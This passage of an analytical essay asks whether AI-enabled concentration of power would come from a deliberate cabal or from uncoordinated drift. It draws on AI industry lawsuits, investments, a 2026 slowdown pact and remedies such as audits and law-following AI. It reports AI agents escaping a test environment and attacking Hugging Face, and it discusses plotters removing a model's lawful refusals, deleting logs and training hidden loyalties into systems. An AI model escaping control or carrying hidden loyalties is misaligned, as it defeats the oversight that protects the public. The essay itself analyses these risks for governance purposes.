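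Automation protects a plot best if it replaces workers before they learn the secret. An engineer who loses her job after seeing the plan still remembers it, and she may be angrier and have less to lose by revealing it. Grimes also expects that removing conspirators quickly would cause "panic and disunity" among the rest.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a company uses its most advanced AI only internally. It argues that companies have strong reasons to do this, because using the AI to speed up their own research could put them further ahead than selling access to it would. Outsiders would then be unable to test the best systems, and the company could accumulate power undetected. This could happen without a conspiracy, though the same secrecy would help a group that was planning one.

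Some of their proposed safeguards work against each other. They want companies to limit who can use the strongest internal systems, which would make theft and misuse harder but would also leave fewer people able to notice wrongdoing by those who still had access. They also propose an oversight board and disclosure to government agencies, which could supply new witnesses. These witnesses would help only if they were independent of the company's leaders, unlike the defence official in the first history, who was one of the five.

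AI could also shorten the time a plan must stay secret. At the lower value of p, a plan involving 10,000 people has a 55% chance of exposure over twenty years but only about 4% over one. A plan that AI made possible in a year could therefore involve far more people at the same risk of exposure.

On the other hand, AI systems could also expose a plot. A model trained to obey the law might refuse to help, or alert somebody outside the group. Plotters could try to train this behaviour out of it, but that would take work, some of which might look suspicious. The system's logs could also keep their instructions. Klein, Drake and Binney knew a great deal but changed little, whereas Snowden had proof, so one person who could copy the logs might endanger a plot more than dozens who could only describe what they had seen. Plotters who controlled the logs could delete them, unless an outside auditor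 already held copies. The model itself could also be tested for as long as anybody used it.

Copies of one AI model tend to respond to the same situation in similar ways, so a million of them would be less independent as witnesses than a million people. Different instructions or information can still lead them to different decisions. If plotters found a way to make one copy cooperate, it would probably work on most of the others. But if they had overlooked a situation in which the model would report them, thousands of copies might do so at once. Replacing people with copies therefore makes small, scattered leaks less likely but leaves the plot more exposed to a single mistake.

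### Partners who become replaceable

The five need one another only while each contributes something the others can't replace. If the two company heads' AI systems became better at persuading the president than the member who advises him, the others would probably drop that member first.

A calculation with invented values shows when betrayal pays. Suppose one of the five values his share of power at 20, sole control at 100 and the result of a failed betrayal at −100. If a betrayal would succeed with probability q, it is worth more than loyalty when

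100q − 100(1 − q) > 20,

or when q is above 60%. Now suppose he also thinks there is a 30% chance that one of the others will strike first, leaving him with −100. Staying loyal is then worth only 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, and he will strike if his chance of success is above 42%. His partners can reason in the same way, so suspicion alone could destroy an alliance that all five would prefer to keep.

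AI could raise q by letting one partner act quickly and without human accomplices. It could also lower q, because each of the five might use AI to watch the others for signs that they are preparing to act. The alliance would be safest if all five could watch equally well, but that seems unlikely when two of them build the AI and the other three have to buy it.

An AI system that enforced their bargain would give the plotters a better chance. Illegal cartels can't ask a court to enforce their agreements, so they rely on monitoring, compensation and threats. The five could build a system that released weapons or computing power only if at least four of them approved, and that automatically compensated anyone whose position weakened. This would be a private version of the trusted enforcer that Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud. It could make an alliance last much longer than a cartel, perhaps even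 after its members fell out.

But the five would first have to trust the enforcer. Its builder could give it a hidden loyalty, and they would know how easy that was because they had all done the same to the government. The person who supplied its chips might be able to shut it down. They could inspect it together, but the defence official would need experts he trusted to do this for him, which would bring more people into the secret. The bargain would also have to cover technologies that did not exist when they made it. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels often broke down because changing conditions forced their members to renegotiate.

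If the enforcer failed, power would not necessarily return to the public. Insiders have been able to remove many dictators because they found people to help them. A ruler whose machines obeyed only him would be much harder to remove. A quarrel among the five could therefore leave one of them in sole control, as the quarrel between Caesar and Pompey left Caesar in control of Rome. The risk of betrayal is a good reason to doubt that a cabal would still have five members in 2040, but it is weaker evidence that the public would have regained power.

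### The ability to plot and the wish to

Automation makes a plot more feasible by reducing the number of people who must agree to it or keep quiet about it, but that doesn't show that anyone will attempt one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a well-placed group tries to seize power, and automation raises its chance of success from 5% to 50%. The risk of a successful seizure rises tenfold, but only from 0.05% to 0.5%. Someone who thinks a plot is likely needs separate evidence about the chance of an attempt, such as private plans or promises.

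The two numbers aren't entirely independent, because better odds could tempt anyone who wants power and holds back only because they expect to fail. But nobody knows how many such people there are, and those who could now succeed alone would have less reason to form a group.

The loss of witnesses isn't evidence of a plot either, because a company that replaces its researchers with AI to save money removes the same people as one that does it to hide something. A board could approve the change in 2030 for purely commercial reasons, and a new chief executive with other ambitions could find in 2035 that hardly anyone was left to notice what he did.

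## What the conduct of AI companies and governments shows so far

Outsiders can read some of the AI industry's private messages because one of OpenAI's founders sued the others. They can also see contracts, election spending and public promises. But no investigator is known to have searched the AI companies' files for a plan to take power, so the public record reveals much more about open rivalry than about whether secret agreements exist.

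### What OpenAI's founders feared

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December, they and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory. Musk especially feared DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought. In early 2016 he wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

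By September 2017 OpenAI needed far more money, and its founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, e-mailed Musk and Altman about worries he shared with Greg Brockman, another founder. He warned that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of work. He wrote that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever argued that it therefore made no sense to let Musk become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive and how this related to his political goals. Musk broke off the talks, left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

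OpenAI's founders did begin with an agreement, but they announced it, and they wanted to stop somebody else from controlling AI. Two years later they suspected one another of the ambition they had attributed to DeepMind. They would have had little reason to argue over who would control AGI if nobody had been thinking about power. If they were a coordinated group in 2015, they broke up over their first serious negotiation. Their e-mails best fit uncoordinated ambition, particularly ambition driven by fear.

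Sutskever's e-mail shows only what he suspected, and he acknowledged that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI. Lawyers on both sides chose which messages to put before the court, and had good reason to pick embarrassing ones. The founders might seem much less interested in power if those messages were read alongside years of routine ones about salaries, servers and software.

Musk's lawsuit ended in May 2026 without settling what each side had intended. He had accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity", as Engadget put it in *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, and Musk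 said he would appeal. The question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when OpenAI raised money remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

Rivals also use lawsuits to fight each other. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. In June another judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

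The trial also made public text messages in which, according to SFist, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were "apparently conspiring against OpenAI". OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about joining a bid to buy the company, and that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had joined. This is closer to secret coordination than anything in the founders' e-mails, since two competitors were privately discussing how to take over a third. The talks did not lead to a joint bid, and such a bid would still have been far more limited than a plan to run a country. But outsiders learned about the talks only because of a lawsuit over something else.

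### Money that ties rivals together

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency for competition and consumer protection, published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In return for their investment, the cloud companies received rights to a share of the AI developers' equity or revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did. Some also had access to confidential technical and business information. The developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

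Later deals have tied the rivals together more closely. In November 2025 Microsoft, already one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. A month earlier, the chipmaker AMD had given OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD in stages, as OpenAI put AMD's chips to use.

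An investor with shares in two competitors has less reason to want them to compete. Suppose it owns 10% of each. If one takes $1 billion of profit from the other, the investor's $100 million gain and $100 million loss cancel out. If a price war costs each company $1 billion, the investor loses $200 million. An investor that receives confidential plans from both could also pass information between them, much as a company can when it sells pricing software to competing landlords.

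These deals have ordinary explanations too. The developers were short of cash and chips, while the cloud companies and chipmakers wanted customers who would commit to buying for years. Different chief executives would probably have signed similar contracts. OpenAI also moved beyond Microsoft when it could, agreeing in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. A group dividing up the industry would have had more reason to keep each developer with its own supplier. So the deals look most like by-product concentration, although they let a few suppliers decide which developers can grow.

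ChatGPT users alleged in court that Microsoft had deliberately undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California threw out their antitrust claim but would not let Microsoft move the dispute into private arbitration.

### AI money on both sides of an election

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety rules for large AI developers. He ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers much of Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political group that raised $125 million in 2025, chose him as its first target. Its largest backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group,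 Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An affiliate of that group paid for advertisements supporting Bores.

Competing interests are a much simpler explanation for this spending than a conspiracy. The two groups disagreed about a law that would impose costs on developers, and each tried to get its way. A cabal of AI leaders could have saved the money by agreeing on a candidate beforehand. It might have staged the quarrel to look divided, but if the conspiracy theory allows for that, nothing the companies did in public could count against it.

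Voters might still lose influence whichever group wins. If one side spends heavily, a candidate on the other side needs a rich supporter too, and another AI company may be the easiest one to find. Candidates could then depend more on the industry as a whole, even though neither group intended this. Two donors who disagree about safety reports might also both oppose nationalising their companies, and a race between their candidates wouldn't give voters a choice on that issue.

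AI companies have also worked together openly. In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, so the companies did not need to cooperate in secret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote suggests that the largest companies' shared interests do not always prevail, but the defeat was short-lived. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December.

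### Agreeing in public to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They were describing the problem of the two developers who keep building although both would be better off if both slowed down.

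Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he proposed three escalating steps and did not ask for a halt. The first was to put independent evaluators inside the leading companies, with continuing access like an employee's. The second was coordination among companies, and the third was coordination among countries. One of his reasons was an incident in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

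| Date in 2026 | What happened | How open it was |
|---|---|---|
| July | Senior employees sign the letter | Public |
| Several weeks before mid-September | OpenAI works with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Private at the time |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis respond in agreement | Public |
| 14 September | Altman says the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption | Public |
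| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms the earlier work | Public |
| 18 September | Four AI subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI | Public |

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, subscribers allege that four companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

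Unlike the telephone customers in *Twombly*, the subscribers can name a time, a place and the people involved, but what the executives agreed to is less clear. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of Amodei's proposal. Someone can agree that an industry should slow down without promising to build anything more slowly. The public statements about pacing quoted in news reports are much less specific than the no-poaching e-mails, and include no rate of progress, limit on computing power or penalty for not complying.

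Lehane's confirmation is harder to interpret, because it means three of the companies were already cooperating before Amodei's public proposal. They may have compared security measures after the attack on Hugging Face, which would be a sensible response to a shared danger. Or they may have discussed how much each would slow down, which could amount to an agreement to restrict competition even if every executive sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

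Amodei himself raised the legal problem when he wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. It may help them in court, since an agreement does not have to be secret to be illegal. But people plotting to take over a state would be unlikely to publish the proposal and ask the state's permission. They would also have little reason to invite evaluators in, since each one could expose them.

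Ambitious rivals might agree to slow down, especially if they were already losing time. OpenAI had paused some of its training over the summer after the Hugging Face attack, so it had reason to want its competitors delayed too. Each company could want the others to slow down for selfish reasons and still welcome a rule that bound everyone. The episode is therefore consistent with a race that its participants openly want to escape, whether out of fear for the world or for their own position.

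Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that Zuckerberg did not endorse the proposal. Meta's position therefore resembles that of the producer that refused to join the methionine cartel. SpaceXAI later tried to have the case against it separated from the others, but a judge refused in November, in what appears to be the *Buist* case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Defendants often try this for tactical reasons, so the attempt is weak evidence of how united the companies were in September.

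An agreement to slow down could still come to serve another purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei also wanted to slow China's progress and widen America's lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared his plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Hadshar's fictional Project Fortress also began as an effort to stay ahead of China.

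### The charge that safety is a pretext

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, thinks Anthropic does have a plan. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. After Amodei's essay, Sacks warned of a duopoly and called the slowdown a pretext for a cartel, according to Loupia.

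The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the argument at greater length. It accepts that Amodei may mean well, but argues that Anthropic could easily afford strict rules that would ruin new companies. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be. According to the magazine, the research group METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

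People who share few of Sacks's political views are suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who ask whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

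Amodei replied to Sacks's original accusation in October 2025. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

Because start-ups below the threshold are exempt, such a law would not kill them off, which is what the magazine fears. But it would weigh most heavily on companies just large enough to challenge the leaders. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Such laws could therefore favour Anthropic now that it is large, even if they exempt its smaller customers.

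Anthropic's reasons for wanting AI rules are uncertain. Amodei recommended testing and auditing AI models to a Senate committee in 2023, when Anthropic still had a tiny share of the market. Rules that favoured large incumbents would then have mostly helped OpenAI and Google. Amodei may have expected Anthropic to become an incumbent later, but sincere concern seems at least as good an explanation for his early advice. By 2026 both concern and self-interest gave him reason to support such rules, so his recent proposals are much weaker evidence of his motives.

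Those proposals are quite broad. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI is moving far too fast for political institutions to keep up. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic has also proposed wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger social safety net. People who wanted the public to lose its leverage would have little reason to suggest a larger safety net. But recommending such policies costs a company almost nothing, because Congress would have to pass them and taxpayers would have to fund them.

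Sacks also has interests, since lighter rules could benefit technology investors. Even if he were right about Anthropic's motives, that would not establish a cartel, which requires other companies to take part. A single company that lobbies for favourable rules is seeking an advantage over its rivals, which is ambition without coordination.

### What the companies got from Washington

Trump did not support the call for a slowdown and, according to Tom's Hardware, called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page of voluntary promises, including internal controls to stop models from hacking, a team to run those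 controls, and outside audits. Trump called the accord "self-policing".

The companies have since accepted some dates. After a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each would also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These dates give outsiders something to check, but nobody can enforce them.

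If Anthropic was trying to capture regulation, it has had little success in Washington. It wanted mandatory testing and a waiver, but the accord imposes no duties on smaller rivals and sets no limit on the pace of development. As late as November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The accord better suited companies that preferred light rules. Meta and Nvidia signed it without having joined Amodei's call, and the president got an agreement that would not hold back an industry he wanted to grow. Lindblom's account would predict this outcome without assuming a private bargain.

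nonplus estimates that an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company is one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration. The accord is far from such an alliance, because it includes fierce competitors and concerns safety controls. The regular meetings are still worth watching, because the people who would have to make such a deal now have a routine reason to meet.

The FTC, another part of the government, is investigating some of the same companies. It confirmed on 30 September that it had opened an inquiry during the summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, relaying Reuters, says that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson began the inquiry before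 OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it also covers METR and that the agency expected to demand information within weeks.

The FTC's investigation is some evidence that the companies do not control the government. But it also gives officials leverage over them, which an ambitious president could use to obtain favours. Nothing made public so far suggests that this has happened. By the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

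### Power "almost by accident"

Amodei said in an interview in February 2026 that power in AI had become concentrated "almost by accident". He heads one of the companies that gained this power, so he has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody has to answer for it. Still, if he only wanted to protect his position, he might have denied that power was concentrated at all.

He knows what he intended, though he may remember his motives as better than they were. He can't know what Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg privately wanted. The 2017 emails suggest that several people were thinking about control long before OpenAI had a successful product. Amodei was working at OpenAI at the time and later left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, where they chose to build models that could compete with the best.

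His remark is more convincing if it refers to who won and how fast. Few people in 2017 could have predicted which companies would lead in 2026, and chance can decide who wins even when every company is trying to. Read that way, the remark is compatible with the e-mails. It would mislead listeners who took it to mean that nobody in the industry had been seeking power.

### Documents that could settle more

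The most useful documents are mostly private. Some could help show whether the companies agreed to slow down, and others whether the charge of regulatory capture is true or whether anyone planned to gain political control.

| Documents | What would suggest a plan or agreement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before 12 September | Promised limits on training, and complaints when someone exceeded them | Discussion only of security and testing |
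| Training plans from before and after that date | Cuts that depend on the others' promises | No change, or cuts that each company had already decided on |
| Anthropic's internal papers on regulation | Support for a rule because it would keep competitors out | Support for rules that staff expect to cost Anthropic business |
| Investors' files on the developers they fund | One developer's plans passed on to another | Separate teams and no shared information |
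| Training records of AI systems sold to governments | Hidden loyalty to a person or company | Independent tests that find none |

Two official processes could reveal some of these. If *Buist* survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs will be able to demand messages about pacing. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, but *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency's inquiry concerns risks to consumers rather than partnerships between companies. Neither process concerns a plan to take over a government.

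Proof of an agreement to slow down would therefore not settle whether the executives had also agreed to rule. To show that, an investigator would need messages about what they meant to do with power over the state, such as whom to put in charge of the armed forces, how to get round an election or how to divide decisions among themselves. Nobody has published such messages, but people with such a plan would have even more reason to avoid a paper trail than Google's Eric Schmidt had over recruiting.

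## What the answer changes about blame and prevention

If an investigator found messages in which the five had divided a country's decisions among themselves, it would be fairly clear whom to blame. It would be much less clear if the files held only contracts, budgets and hiring plans. Perhaps millions of people will have contributed to an unplanned result, and most will have done nothing that anyone would normally call wrong.

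### Responsibility without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms of this kind in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She can't afford anything near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and finds a small flat further away. The landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, so she and her children may become homeless. Neither the developer nor the landlord has broken the law. Young calls this a structural injustice because many people, acting in accepted ways, together put Sandy in danger.

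Blaming someone means holding them at fault for a harm they have already caused, and it tends to clear everyone else. Young proposed that everyone whose actions feed an unjust process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. People with more power over the process, or more to gain from it, have to do more. She kept ordinary blame for those who break the law or deliberately do wrong. On her account, every member of a cabal would be guilty. If the concentration of power was unplanned, a customer who bought cheap AI, a minister who signed a contract and the head of an AI company would all share responsibility for changing it, but the company head would have far more of it.

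Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that Young's account lets people off too easily. Someone who has a duty to help change things and does nothing for ten years is at fault for those ten years. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), Maeve McKeown argues that powerful people deserve blame for a structural injustice if they could have prevented it but didn't, or if they kept it going because they gained from it. This seems right for AI. Young's account suits customers, who can change almost nothing alone, but a company head who ignored years of warnings shouldn't escape blame on the same grounds.

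### Foreseeing it and carrying on

A company head might expect his company's growth to leave most people without a say, yet carry on and make a fortune from it. He has made no agreement with anyone, so he isn't part of a coordinated group. One test of whether he is seeking power is what he would do if he made the same profits but power stayed widely spread. He belongs with the ambitious rivals if he would then look for another way to gain power, but if he would be content, concentrating it was never his aim.

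Most people would probably blame him either way. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Of those asked, 82% said he harmed it intentionally. In a version where the programme would help the environment and he cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. The experiment shows how people use the word "intentionally", which doesn't settle how much blame he deserves.

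In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined a conspiracy merely by knowing how the buyers would use them. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor huge amounts of morphine for years and encouraged him with bulk discounts. An AI company that sells a president ordinary office software is like the sugar sellers, but one that spends years adapting military systems to obey him personally looks much more like the wholesaler.

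The company head may reply that somebody else would do the same if he stopped. Suppose he is nearly right, and his leaving would cut the chance of extreme concentration only from 40% to 39%. In a country of 300 million people, that would still save, on average, three million people's say in how they live. But a less careful successor might raise the chance, so leaving isn't always best. A developer caught in a race has a fair excuse for not stopping alone, since building is in its interest whatever the rival does, but a much weaker one for spending money to defeat a law that would have stopped everyone.

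### Which measures address which cause

A measure that would stop a plot may do nothing to prevent a small elite from gaining control without a plan, and vice versa. In the table, "plan" includes one person's plan as well as a group's.

| Measure | Mainly addresses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Plans | Somebody has to train a hidden loyalty into a system, so testers may find it before a ministry uses the system |
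| AI that follows the law | Plans | A machine that refuses illegal orders replaces the soldier who might have refused |
| Approval by several people | Plans | A would-be ruler needs accomplices again |
| Taxes on large fortunes and AI profits | Drift | They slow the growth of fortunes that earn more than everyone else's |
| Wider ownership | Drift | People who lose their wages keep an income |
| Competition policy | Drift | A government or customer can change suppliers |
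| Collective bargaining | Drift | People who can't withhold anything valuable alone may be able to do so together |
| Transparency and better public information | Both | People can resist a plot or a trend only if they can see it |

There is some evidence that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the objective was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A ministry should therefore ask for access to a system's internals and training data before buying it. But a company that made a system secretly loyal to the company's head would probably try harder to conceal this than researchers running an exercise.

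Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse illegal orders even from the people they work for. That would obstruct a president who tried to cancel an election. But this safeguard depends on what the law forbids, so it would not have obstructed the richest Venetian families, who changed the law first, and it would do little about drift, in which hardly anybody breaks a law.

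Rules that require several people's approval have to apply to the person at the top too. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch without anyone's consent.

Wealth taxes may need to be much higher if AI raises returns. If one family earns 7% a year and everyone else earns 5%, a yearly tax of about 1.9% on the family's fortune would stop it from gaining on the rest. If those returns rose to 35% and 25%, the tax would have to be about 7.4%. Wider ownership would spread income but leave control where it was if the shares didn't carry enough votes, as Meta's shareholders have found.

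Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) therefore propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their rights and appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies over pay and permitted uses. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have so much political influence. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because people still need capital to profit from them.

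This would give people something to withhold after their labour had lost its value, as long as AI companies still needed new information from people. If models could learn mostly from their own output or from what developers had already collected, the coalition would have little to bargain with. Vincent and colleagues also want governments to clarify or expand antitrust rules, because writers who set terms together through a joint venture may look like a cartel.

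Transparency addresses both causes because, as Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, rapid change or deliberate deception may make people lose track of events. Plain reports on who supplies the army's AI and how easily the army could change supplier would help in both cases. They would help less against conspirators who could falsify them, so outsiders would need to be able to check the reports.

### Weakening companies may strengthen a president

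An agency that could block dangerous AI models would make it harder for a company head to act against the government. It would also give a president who controlled the agency a way to reward loyal developers and punish the rest. On nonplus's estimates, company leaders acting against the state account for about 8 percentage points of risk. A law that halved this would cut the risk by 4 points, but the benefit would disappear if the law also added 4 points to the chance that a president seized power.

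Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that AI poses risks to national security but fears that the response could put AI under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* adds that Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice about how the government uses AI. If major deployments needed legislators' approval, as treaties and senior appointments need the Senate's, legislators could consider a particular system before the president came to rely on it.

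How much discretion a regulator has also matters. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses regulating AI companies according to how risky their work is. This would give companies a reason to use safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and let them advance when they had strong evidence of safety. But assessing risk is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse this scheme more easily than a fixed limit on computing power, which would be cruder but would make favouritism easier to spot.

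Weakening the government carries the opposite risk. A company that can refuse to let the army use its models for certain purposes might stop a president's coup, but it might also overrule an elected government on a lawful question of defence. If no other supplier is good enough, the company's head would have a veto that nobody voted for. Measures that bind both the company and the government avoid some of this conflict. A system that refuses illegal orders should refuse them from its maker as well as from the president, and a court can enforce the same disclosure rules against both.

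### Slowing down together may create a cartel

An agreement among developers to slow down could end a race that none of them wants. But it would also bring together the people others fear might plot, and the 2026 proposals to pace AI development drew objections of that kind. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why the agreement might be illegal even if its purpose is good. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering their justification. Courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output this way, and they could see a joint pause as such an agreement.

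In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause work when a model shows dangerous abilities. The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
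| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to stop when any of their models fails a test | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and stops when the auditor reports a failure | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back the others |
| Legal requirement | The law orders developers to stop | None for complying |

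Felstead points out that the promises, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold are also evidence of an agreement. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. European law may leave more room for cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines cooperation between AI developers under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which exempts some agreements that promote technical progress if consumers share the benefit and competition remains.

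AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, which is a good precedent for sharing warnings about security flaws. Mondaq notes that this doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

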